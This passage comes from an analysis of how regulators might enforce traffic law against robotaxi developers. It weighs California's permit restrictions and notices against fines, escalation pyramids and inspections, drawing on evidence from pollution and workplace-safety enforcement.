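| Immobilizations, when a car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | Every quarter |
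| System failures that prevent the software from driving reliably | Every quarter |
| Miles driven autonomously | Every quarter |
| Safety defects reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency | The same day |
| Notices of noncompliance | Within 72 or 24 hours of receipt |

Developers with testing permits must report hard braking as well, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. SFMTA objected that San Francisco, where most of the state's driverless miles have been driven, has almost no such roads.

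This is a large improvement on the old rules, but it doesn't always provide early warning. A car that blocks a street on 1 July need not appear in a report until 30 September. The DMV originally proposed monthly reports of immobilizations.

The definitions also allow some incidents to go unreported. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly committee. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if the car can't continue and someone has to drive or retrieve it. A car that blocks a lane for half an hour while it waits for advice from a remote worker, and drives away by itself, might not count. SFMTA raised this problem before the DMV finished the rules. It also asked the DMV to make developers report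 citations from speed cameras, which need no officer at the roadside, but the final deployment rules don't require this.

Software updates are another gap. To get a permit, a developer has to submit a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe. The DMV considered requiring a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after developers said that "material" was unclear and that the work would be burdensome. The DMV can ask for a new description, but it first has to suspect that something has changed.

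### Britain's version

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also ties continued operation to government permission. A company must show that its vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and it then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The act's safety standard is a careful and competent human driver, which gives officials a reference point, although they still have to decide what such a driver would have done.

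Much like California's DMV, the British regulator can demand information and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization. It can also order a company to take particular steps to fix a problem, and it can fine a company that breaks the rules. Ministers can require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, which would avoid the problem of the single copy in the glove compartment. The act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Much of this depends on later regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience to compare with California's.

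### Would the regulator use its powers?

A threat of suspension only works if the developer believes it. While suspension and revocation were the DMV's only formal powers, it seldom used them. The Assembly committee counted only two actions against developers in all the years of testing. A regulator may hesitate to punish a few hundred illegal turns if its only penalty would shut down the company.

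Operational restrictions help because a smaller sanction can deter more than a larger one if the regulator is more willing to impose it. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a 30-day suspension. Its expected loss is $750,000, so it doesn't make the $2 million repair. If it instead expects a 40 percent chance of losing half its fleet for 30 days, its expected loss is $3 million and it makes the repair. The DMV has used the new power at least once, when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, as Kelety reported.

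A suspension also harms passengers. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California, and a 30-day suspension would cancel nearly all of a month's trips. Some passengers would take taxis or drive themselves instead. If human drivers crash more often than the suspended cars, the suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents. This is a serious objection to suspending a whole fleet for a minor fault, but a much weaker one to restricting the cars only on the roads or in the weather where the fault appears. To impose such a narrow restriction, the regulator has to know what those conditions are, so it needs good answers to its data requests.

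A restriction can also be too mild to prompt a repair. If staying off a few roads costs the developer $20,000 a day, its losses would take 100 days to match the cost of a $2 million repair. In the meantime, the public would be safe from the fault on those roads, but passengers would get no service there.

The California DMV's discretion is harder to defend. It can act against a permit when cars pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as the law firm Covington points out. To restrict test cars immediately, the DMV needs "data, or evidence" of an imminent hazard, but for commercial fleets its own "determination" is enough. If the developer asks for a hearing, the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints will conduct it.

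Such a regulator may feel pressure from both elected officials and developers. During the power cut, San Francisco's mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets, and a mayor could also press the DMV to act. Developers have influence too, as the DMV's retreat from fixed deadlines showed. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the rules, the agency's director praised them for supporting the growth of the industry as well as public safety. An agency with both aims may find it awkward to shut down the state's largest operator.

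Fines don't remove discretion, because police still choose which cars to cite, but a single officer can't close a business. The DMV could limit its discretion by announcing in advance that a certain number of notices per million miles would trigger a review. Developers could predict this more easily, and politicians would find it harder to influence. But it would also penalize a developer whose cars operate in a city where police issue notices more readily. Mileage figures by county and large city would have helped the DMV correct for this, but it declined SFMTA's request for them. Industry also has concerns about automatic rules. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, urged the DMV not to suspend driverless permits automatically over a trucking company's related problems, such as maintenance.

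### A notice with no stated consequence

In a June paper, the Assembly committee complained that the rules specify no penalty for a notice of noncompliance and do not make clear what the DMV will do with one. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported the DMV's answer that repeated or severe noncompliance may lead to incremental enforcement, up to suspension or revocation. The DMV had cut an enforcement clause from the section on notices for test cars, explaining that other sections already gave it the power to enforce.

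A developer that hides a traffic violation notice can have its permit restricted or suspended, because breaking any of the deployment rules is a ground for either. But no listed ground is simply a number of traffic violations, so a developer can't work out what will happen after its tenth notice.

A notice with no fine attached can still matter, though, if it makes a suspension more likely. With $15 million at stake in a suspension, a notice that raised the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would cost the developer $15,000 on average. To match a $115 ticket, it would have to raise the chance by only about one in 130,000. The Teamsters' "courtesy note" could therefore cost much more than the ticket they wanted, if the developer expects someone at the DMV to read it and act. If the developer expects the DMV to file the notices without acting on them, even the $115 ticket would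 be a stronger incentive.

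## The case for escalating from warnings to fines to loss of the permit

Some scholars of regulation would base all enforcement on the expectation that a mild first response can be followed by harsher ones. The regulator would begin with a warning, fine a developer that ignored it, and revoke the permit if the fines failed. A government would not have to choose between fining developers and revoking their permits, because the threat of each penalty would make the step below it more effective.

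### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of this approach is the enforcement pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion is at the wide base because regulators should use it most often, fines are above it, and loss of the license is at the narrow top. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it complies.

Ayres and Braithwaite would have regulators start with persuasion, partly because companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives whose companies had been through scandals, and found that they cared about their reputation even when the bad publicity did little damage to profits. Regulators who treat such people as criminals may lose their goodwill. Companies then look for loopholes, and officials write more and more specific rules to close them. Punishment is also expensive. Ayres and Braithwaite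 wrote that a mining inspectorate that relies on it will spend "more time in court than in mines".

A company that cares only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore adopted the tit-for-tat strategy, which John Scholz had applied to regulation in the 1980s. The regulator cooperates first, switches to punishment as soon as the company evades the rules, and forgives it once it complies again. This lets an evasive company exploit the regulator's leniency only once and spares cooperative companies the expense of a legal fight.

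The power to suspend a permit matters even if the regulator hardly ever uses it. Suppose the regulator warns the developer about the fault that costs $2 million to repair. If the fault is still there in 60 days, the regulator will charge a $500,000 fine and may then suspend the permit for 30 days, which would cost the developer $17 million including the repair. If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance of suspension, ignoring the warning costs it $3.9 million on average, so it makes the repair and pays no penalty. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, ignoring the warning costs only $1.35 million on average, which is less than the repair, so neither the warning nor the fine gets the fault corrected.

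California's graduated permit restrictions provide some middle steps, although its system has no fine between the police notice and the restriction.

### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly complied with pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were small and rare. On Becker's reasoning, many more firms should have broken the rules. As Friesen (2001) summarizes it in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Harrington's answer was that firms also consider how the regulator will treat them next.

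In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the lenient group and charges it low fines or none. When it catches a firm violating, it moves the firm to a strict group with more inspections and higher fines. The firm can return only after an inspection finds it complying.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on students with these numbers, in experimental dollars:

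| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for violating | $10 | $150 |
| Possible move | To the strict group if caught violating | 90% chance of return if inspected and found complying |

Suppose complying costs $200 each period, and the game always has a 90 percent chance of continuing for another period. A firm in the strict group that considers only the present period should violate, because the expected fine is $50 less than the cost of complying.

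But violating also keeps the firm in the strict group. If it complies, it has a 45 percent chance of leaving (a 50 percent chance of inspection times a 90 percent chance of release if inspected). Over the rest of the game, a firm that complies only in the strict group pays nearly $280 less if it starts in the lenient group. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, release is worth about $250, so a 45 percent chance of it is worth about $112. By violating, the firm would save $50 but give up that $112, so it complies. With these numbers, an expected fine of $150 is enough to make a firm comply at a cost of up to about $350. Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage."

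In the lenient group, the prospect of being moved to the strict group costs a violator about $50 on average, five times the expected fine. But the two together come to only $60, so a firm whose compliance cost is $200 violates until the regulator catches it. Over a long period, it would comply less than a third of the time. Friesen showed that if the regulator's goal is full compliance, dividing firms into groups has no advantage over inspecting them all equally, because a firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the strict group.

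This is less of a problem for software. In Harrington's model, a firm pays to comply in every period, as it would to run a filter on a chimney. A developer that has repaired a fault has little reason to bring it back when the regulator relaxes, though it might test its next update less carefully.

The students behaved roughly as the model predicts, but less consistently. With a $200 cost and a 90 percent chance of release, they complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient group, compared with predictions of 100 percent and zero. They also violated more when Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance of release to 10 percent. At 10 percent, a firm with a $200 cost does better by violating forever, because compliance is so unlikely to get it released. A regulator may therefore weaken a restriction by being vague about how a developer can get it lifted.

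Firms may also have complied for other reasons. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper, suggests that an agency may tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs, but a robotaxi regulator would rarely know what a repair costs.

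### What escalation does for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies have enforced air pollution law much as Harrington described. Plants with serious or repeated violations become "high priority violators" and face more inspections and higher fines until they resolve every outstanding violation. A large Texas oil refinery got this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve led to a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When it had another small release the next year, regulators doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery lost the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

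Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this escalation achieves, using records of inspections, violations, fines and investments for 107,705 plants in seven industrial sectors between 2007 and 2013. High priority violators made a pollution-control investment in 17.5 percent of quarters, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary violators. The worst violators may have had more to fix, so this difference doesn't prove that scrutiny caused the investment.

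The researchers therefore built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and status it can expect if it doesn't. They estimated the costs that best explained the plants' behavior. For the most common type of plant, investing was as unwelcome as a $450,000 fine and a single inspection as unwelcome as a $37,400 fine, although some other types seemed to benefit from inspections. The researchers then simulated what plants would do under different fines.

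| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fine equal to the extra pollution damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

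Without escalation, the same total in fines would allow 164 percent more pollution damage. To keep the damage at the same level, regulators would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Part of the benefit comes from differences between plants. Those that can fix a problem cheaply may do so while fines are low, and regulators can save the high fines for the rest. Blundell and colleagues found that escalation achieved more when their model let plants differ, which makes Raymond's objection somewhat less worrying.

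The fines in the last row of the table are close to what Becker recommended. They reduce pollution damage by 14 percent compared with the existing system, but the average fine is 173 times as high. A government that could easily impose such fines would get cleaner air from them than from the existing escalation, but the argument for escalation is that governments usually can't. Blundell and colleagues mention bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps, all of which would also limit fines on a robotaxi company.

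The $4.04 million estimate comes from simulations and has a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true effect of removing escalation could be much smaller or larger. The simulations without escalation also removed the other drawbacks of high priority status, such as bad publicity, so higher fines for repeat offenders don't account for the whole effect. The researchers had to infer most investments from official records that a violation had been resolved. The study is good evidence for raising fines and scrutiny together, but none of the simulations involved closing a plant, so it can't show how much the threat of losing a permit would add.

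### Should the first violation be free?

Blundell and colleagues give a simple example of why a regulator might not fine a first violation. If a plant's violation happened by chance, fining it immediately cannot undo the violation. If the regulator instead fines only plants that fail to invest afterward, plants have the same reason to invest, and those that invest pay nothing.

The example leaves out anything the plant could have done before its first violation. AI developers can test their systems before release, and letting a first violation go without a fine would discourage that testing. The regulator could instead charge an ordinary fine from the first violation and escalate only against developers that are slow to make repairs.

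Escalation also has to work differently for a fleet than for a person. A driver's second offense suggests that the first penalty didn't work. But a fleet of 1,000 cars that commits 100 violations a day will produce a second violation about 15 minutes after the first. If each violation moved the developer up a step, it could face suspension before its engineers had read the first notice. It makes more sense to escalate if the fault remains after a deadline for fixing it. The regulator would then need the fleet's records to tell whether a new violation came from the old fault.

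### What the steps depend on

A threat of harsher treatment later works only on a company that expects to still be in business. Most robotaxi developers plan to deal with the same regulator for years, but a startup that is running out of money may not. In the Harrington example, the firm in the strict group stops complying if the chance of the game continuing falls below about 49 percent.

The regulator also has to be willing to escalate. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for a water pollution violation reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Plants that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the one that had, apparently because they took the regulator more seriously. Escalating once may therefore make a regulator's later warnings to all companies more effective. The effect could be weaker for robotaxis, because there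 are few developers to learn from one another's penalties.

Escalation doesn't work if the authorities don't see the violations. If inspections in both of Harrington's groups were five times rarer, a firm in the strict group would comply only if compliance cost less than about $47, down from about $350. That threshold falls by more than a factor of five because rarer inspections also make it harder for the firm to earn release from the group. The regulator also has to be able to send inspectors where they are needed. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department whose inflexible use of staff made it harder to adjust its inspections.

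A more political objection is that persuasion gives well-connected companies time. A company with good lawyers and lobbyists can promise a repair, dispute the cause and ask for an extension while appearing cooperative. If a regulator spends 60 days on persuasion and 90 on fines, a fault that causes 100 violations a day will cause 15,000 before the permit is at risk. A smaller competitor with the same fault but fewer contacts might risk losing its permit much sooner.

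Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that cooperation between regulators and companies can lead to corruption and to capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. They proposed letting public interest groups join the negotiations. For robotaxis, a pedestrians' or disability group could see what the developer had promised and object when it missed a deadline. This would make private favors harder, but the group would need access to technical evidence and people who could understand it. Published deadlines for each step would also help, if the regulator kept to them.

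Some faults are too dangerous for a gradual approach. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as always beginning enforcement at the bottom. That rule is reasonable for cars that stop too long in bus lanes but not for cars that run red lights. The regulator needs the power to skip the warning for dangerous faults, as California's DMV can when it finds an imminent hazard.

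## Do fines change what companies do?

In Becker's model, a company compares the penalty it expects with the cost of obeying the law. Any threat to suspend a permit depends on the same assumption. Researchers have tested it mainly on pollution, workplace safety and financial crime. Criminologists who pool studies of many kinds of corporate crime find little sign that punishment works, but economists who follow the same factories over several years find that it works well.

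### Reviews of corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest review, written for the Campbell Collaboration, a publisher of systematic reviews of social policy. It summarizes 106 studies of legal measures against corporate crime, defined as any punishable conduct by a company or by employees acting for it, and averages the results for each type of measure. "Punitive sanctions" included fines, but also arrests, prosecutions and prison sentences. "Regulatory policy" included inspections and the size of an agency's staff or budget.

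These were their main results for companies, from studies that compared companies without following them over time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
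| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A correlation relates the amount of a measure, such as the number of inspections, to the amount of offending. A group difference is the gap in offending, in standard deviations, between companies that experienced the measure and companies that didn't.

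Neither average for punitive sanctions is statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates methods of reducing crime, relies on this review to rate corporate deterrence "Ineffective". The evidence is too imprecise to support that rating. The first interval in the table includes zero, but it also includes effects larger than the one for combined measures, so punitive sanctions could be useless or modestly useful. For regulatory policy, CrimeSolutions cites the 18 correlations but leaves out the eight group differences, which strongly suggest the opposite. Simpson and colleagues also overlooked the group differences when they wrote in their own summary that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies.

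The two results for regulatory policy are hard to reconcile. Simpson and colleagues guessed that beyond some point, more regulation makes companies defiant. A simpler explanation is that regulators inspect the worst offenders most often, which would make inspections and offending rise together even if every inspection reduced offending.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analyzed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers concluded that a mixture of interventions would probably work best, which they compared to the responsive regulation that Braithwaite recommends.

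The evidence for combining measures is weaker than it appears. In the 2014 review, Simpson and colleagues put a study in the combined category when it merged several measures into one score and they couldn't separate the effects. One such study was a survey that added together managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. This kind of study doesn't compare companies that face both fines and inspections with companies that face only one. Merged scores may also produce more consistent correlations because averaging several imprecise answers removes some of the error. The effect is also small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

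Most of the averages in the 2014 review rest on fewer than ten studies. Many of those studies couldn't show whether the punishment came before the change in behavior, or whether something else caused both. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, sanction studies that lacked statistical controls found stronger deterrence than those that had them. Studies based on self-reports mostly found more deterrence than studies based on official records. Only one of the roughly 159 effect sizes concerned consumer safety, the category closest to a faulty robotaxi, while nearly half concerned the environment.

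*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a book chapter with the same title as the Campbell review, draws heavily on meta-analysis and concludes that financial penalties produce some compliance, but apparently only in the short term and only when they are very high. It describes the effects of regulatory sanctions on companies as "wildly inconsistent".

### Fines at paper mills

Water pollution is easier to study than most corporate crime because large American paper mills have to report their discharges every month. These reports let researchers see violations that no inspector caught. Shimshack and Ward studied the reports that 217 mills filed between 1988 and 1996 and found that one more fine reduced a state's violation rate by about two-thirds.

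The mills committed 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants, and the authorities imposed only 24 fines for them. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Averaged over all 423 violations, they come to about $2,700 each, an amount that would be unlikely to bankrupt a paper mill.

The two-thirds reduction also started from a low rate. In an average month, a little over 2 percent of mills were in violation. A state with ten mills would therefore have about two and a half violations a year, and a fine would prevent between one and two of them.

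A simple comparison gives nearly the same result as Shimshack and Ward's statistical model, which is reassuring because there were only 24 fines. States had 62 percent fewer violations in the year after a fine than in other years. The model also allowed for differences between mills, seasons, changes in production and the regulators' habit of inspecting likely violators.

The 44 formal actions that authorities took without a fine, such as administrative orders and "formal notices of noncompliance", had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of a fine. A mill that received a formal notice had seen that few violations led to anything worse. These results are a reason to doubt that California's police notices, which have almost the same name, will work unless the DMV visibly restricts permits because of them.

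Other environmental researchers mostly agree that enforcement works. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence, most of it American, in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They found that enforcement consistently reduced later violations, both at the targeted company and at others, and that it also reduced pollution. Their conclusion covers inspections and penalties together, so it is only partly about fines.

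### How a fine reaches other companies

Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine reduced violations throughout the state by about 64 percent, not counting any extra effect on the fined mill. Including that effect raised the estimate to 67 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that managers know what their mill would save by exceeding its limit but have to guess how the authorities will respond. Managers expect a tougher response after the authorities fine a neighboring mill, and a weaker one after violations go unpunished. They give more weight to recent events, which would explain why the effect on other mills fell from 64 percent in the first year to about 27 percent in the second.

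Surveys suggest that managers notice what happens to other companies, though not in much detail. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a survey of 233 firms by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan. 89 percent of respondents could recall an enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent had done something in response to one. They often knew what the other firm had done wrong but couldn't remember how much it had paid. In related interviews, few managers said they had rushed to fix the same problem at their own plant, but more said the news had made them pay attention to environmental rules in general. The researchers concluded that another firm's fine works more as a reminder than as a threat.

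Enforcement against one company does not always affect others. Gray and Shadbegian studied 521 manufacturing plants near three large cities and found that inspections improved compliance at neighboring plants, but only within the same state. In an Oregon survey, small companies were much less likely than large ones to have heard about enforcement against others. In the same survey, 38 percent of companies reported making changes after hearing about an inspection elsewhere, compared with 14 percent after hearing about a penalty, apparently because inspections got more publicity.

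For driverless cars, the state-border result matters because a company can operate in several states under different regulators. A fine in California might do little to change the behavior of a developer that operates only in Texas. But if a developer runs the same software in both states, a repair prompted by one state's fine would help the other state too.

### Larger fines or more of them?

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine deters a company that cares only about averages as much as doubling the probability of detection does. The paper mills seem to have responded more to whether the authorities fined anyone than to the size of the fine. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1 percent increase in the size of fines reduced violations by about 0.11 percent. At that rate, doubling the size of fines would reduce violations by only about 7 percent. Imposing one more fine, by contrast, would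 reduce them by about two-thirds.

Shimshack describes a study in which Stafford followed 8,411 facilities through a change in hazardous waste rules that raised the possible penalties between tenfold and twentyfold. The probability of a violation fell by about 15 percent, which is a useful improvement but a very small one for such a large increase. One possible reason is that regulators did not impose the higher penalties that the new rules allowed.

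Both results are hard to reconcile with the 2021 chapter's view that fines work only when they are very high. The kind of offense may explain part of the difference. A cartel that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from price-fixing won't stop for a $48,000 fine, but a mill can often avoid a discharge violation by maintaining its equipment or paying closer attention. The chapter's other point, that the effect is short-lived, matches what happened at the mills.

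Robotaxi faults probably include both kinds. A company might correct a badly drawn map in an afternoon if a fine drew its managers' attention to the problem. The size of the fine should matter much more for a fault that costs $2 million to repair. The mill data don't provide evidence on such expensive repairs, because Shimshack and Ward didn't observe what it cost each mill to comply.

The benefits of a fine may last longer for fleet software than they did at the mills, because a software repair usually stays in place. But if a fine works mainly as a reminder, the company would need another one when the next fault appears.

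### Inspections

Workplace safety offers the strongest evidence on inspections, because regulators have sometimes chosen workplaces by lottery. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

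The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they built their comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. This makes the study less like a clinical trial than its title suggests. The Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate, but accepted that inspections probably explain at least part of the improvement.

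The same team later studied a program at OSHA, the federal agency, that did keep records of its lottery. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarizes it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study covered 13,251 workplaces, chosen for the program because their injury rates were high. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. Only four-fifths of the selected workplaces were inspected, and at those the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. If inspections had no effect, a result this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time, so the foundation called the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong.

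The true effect may be larger, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. In a later analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Inspections look cheap even by the lower estimate, costing OSHA about $3,400 each, or $4,250 per serious injury prevented, excluding what employers spent on safety.

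Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. Simply inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A regulator of driverless cars could likewise concentrate its data requests on the fleets and districts with the most expected violations.

These studies support surveillance, but they don't test permit monitoring. An OSHA inspector who finds a hazard can propose a fine, but a warehouse doesn't need an OSHA operating permit that the agency could suspend. Employers may have improved because the inspector pointed out a problem, because they feared a fine, or for both reasons. In an older study that Shimshack cites, Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries significantly more than inspections without them. They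 also found that the effect of inspections shrank from about 19 percent in the early 1980s to 1 percent in the 1990s, so even a well-measured effect may not last as industries and agencies change.

### Press releases

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily. The threshold was $40,000, according to *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), an account in the trade magazine Safety+Health of research by the economist Matthew Johnson. An employer fined $41,000 would usually appear in a press release, while one fined $39,000 would not. Because the fines are nearly the same, a difference in what happens afterward is probably due to the publicity.

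Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure how press releases affected other workplaces. Those workplaces had fewer injuries and complied much better, by 73 percent according to the building magazine JLC. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. At $3,400 each, those would cost about $700,000.

The publicity around OSHA's fines complicates the comparison between fines and surveillance. OSHA had to inspect a workplace and impose a fine before it had anything to publicize, but the publicity had an effect that the money alone did not. If the same is true of robotaxis, much of a fine's effect could depend on whether other companies and the public hear about it.

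Johnson's evidence suggests employers improved because they feared a costly reaction from their workers. According to the American Economic Association, he thinks weaker unions and the decline of local newspapers could reduce the effect, though workers can now publicize bad practices on social media. A driverless car has no driver who might quit or join a union over its faults. Passengers could switch to a competitor, but many illegal turns inconvenience other people rather than the passenger. Robotaxi accidents tend to make the news anyway, so publicity from a regulator might add most for ordinary violations that reporters miss, if the regulator published them by company and by miles driven.

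### The day-care fine

A fine can also make behavior worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centers. After four weeks of observation, six centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. When the centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late just as often. The four centers that never charged a fine saw no such increase.

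The familiar explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a center would do if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. A $3 fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents remembered this after the fine ended.

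The second explanation applies more easily to companies. Suppose a robotaxi developer avoids stopping in bus lanes because it isn't sure whether the regulator would restrict its permit. If the state then announces a $50 fine and the developer assumes that is the whole penalty, it may stop there more often. The state could avoid this by making clear that the regulator could still restrict the permit after the developer pays the fine.

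But the experiment is weak evidence about companies in general. It involved parents at ten centers, a tiny fine and a breach of good manners. Most companies have lawyers who can tell them what the law allows a regulator to do, so they learn less from a new fine than the parents did. Violations fell at the paper mills, where the smallest fine was $500. Waymo's parking tickets might be a closer comparison to the experiment, since a ticket is small and a company can easily treat it as a fee.

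Guilt can matter in companies too, because people run them. Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about treating well-meaning executives as criminals is a version of the familiar explanation. An engineer who takes pride in a car that complies with the law might find it harder to argue for a repair once the finance department has shown that paying the fines is cheaper. No study of corporate fines described here measures how often this happens.

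### Why the studies disagree

Regulators don't fine companies at random. Suppose most plants violate their limits in 2 percent of months, but a few careless ones do so in 20 percent. The regulator fines the careless plants, which cuts their violation rate in half. A researcher who then compares the two groups will find violations in 10 percent of months at the fined plants and 2 percent at the others, so the fines will seem to have raised the violation rate fivefold.

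Something similar happened in the paper mill data. In Shimshack and Ward's simplest analysis, mills that had recently paid a fine appeared somewhat more likely to violate than other mills in their state, and mills that had received a formal notice appeared much more likely to do so. When they allowed for each mill's long-run record, mills that had recently paid a fine appeared less likely to violate, and the relationship between formal notices and violations nearly disappeared, although neither new estimate was statistically significant.

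Comparing a company with its own past causes the opposite problem. Levine (2012), testifying to a House subcommittee about the California inspections, pointed out that injuries usually fall after a sudden increase. If a serious accident brings in the inspectors, they may get credit for an improvement that would have happened without them. A study of fines that follow unusually bad months will overestimate deterrence for the same reason.

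Because a fine also deters other companies, studies that look for its effect only at the company that paid will underestimate it. If a fine reduces violations by 67 percent at the fined mill and by 64 percent at its neighbors, a comparison between them will show almost no benefit. The researcher may conclude that the fine failed, even though it reduced violations at all the mills. This could explain some of the weak results in the reviews of corporate crime, particularly in studies that compare companies under the same regulator at a single time.

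Another difficulty is that enforcement changes how many violations the authorities see. Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and inspectors find 10 percent of them, so the official count is ten. The state then starts issuing fines and doubles its inspections, and inspectors now find 20 percent. If the company reduces its violations to 80, inspectors will find 16, so the official count will rise by 60 percent even though actual violations fell by 20 percent.

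Levine gave an example from the late 1980s, when OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large manufacturing plants for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled, most likely because the plants had begun recording more of their injuries. To avoid this problem, he and his colleagues counted workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives employers no new reason to record them.

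Shimshack and Ward relied on the mills' own reports, so a mill might have responded to fines by reporting less pollution. They found no significant difference between the pollution mills reported in months when an inspector was present and in other months. This is reassuring, but they concede that a mill could have cleaned up temporarily for the visit. Employees responsible for false reports could also go to prison, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest than most companies have when they report minor violations.

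The effect of fines is hard to separate from the effect of surveillance, because a regulator that becomes stricter usually does more of both. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied held discharge permits, reported every month and were inspected about once a year. They found that one more fine did much more good than one more inspection, but they warn that this holds only for small changes from the existing level, since any system needs some way of checking discharges. Their study is therefore good evidence for adding fines to permit monitoring, but it can't show what fines would achieve if nobody were collecting the mills' reports.

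Penalties may add little where surveillance is already heavy, as in nuclear power. Feinstein's study of 17 American nuclear generators, which Shimshack also reviews, found no evidence that safety sanctions deterred violations at the penalized plant or at others. Each plant had a permanent on-site inspector, and other inspectors visited more than once a month. But with only 17 generators, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

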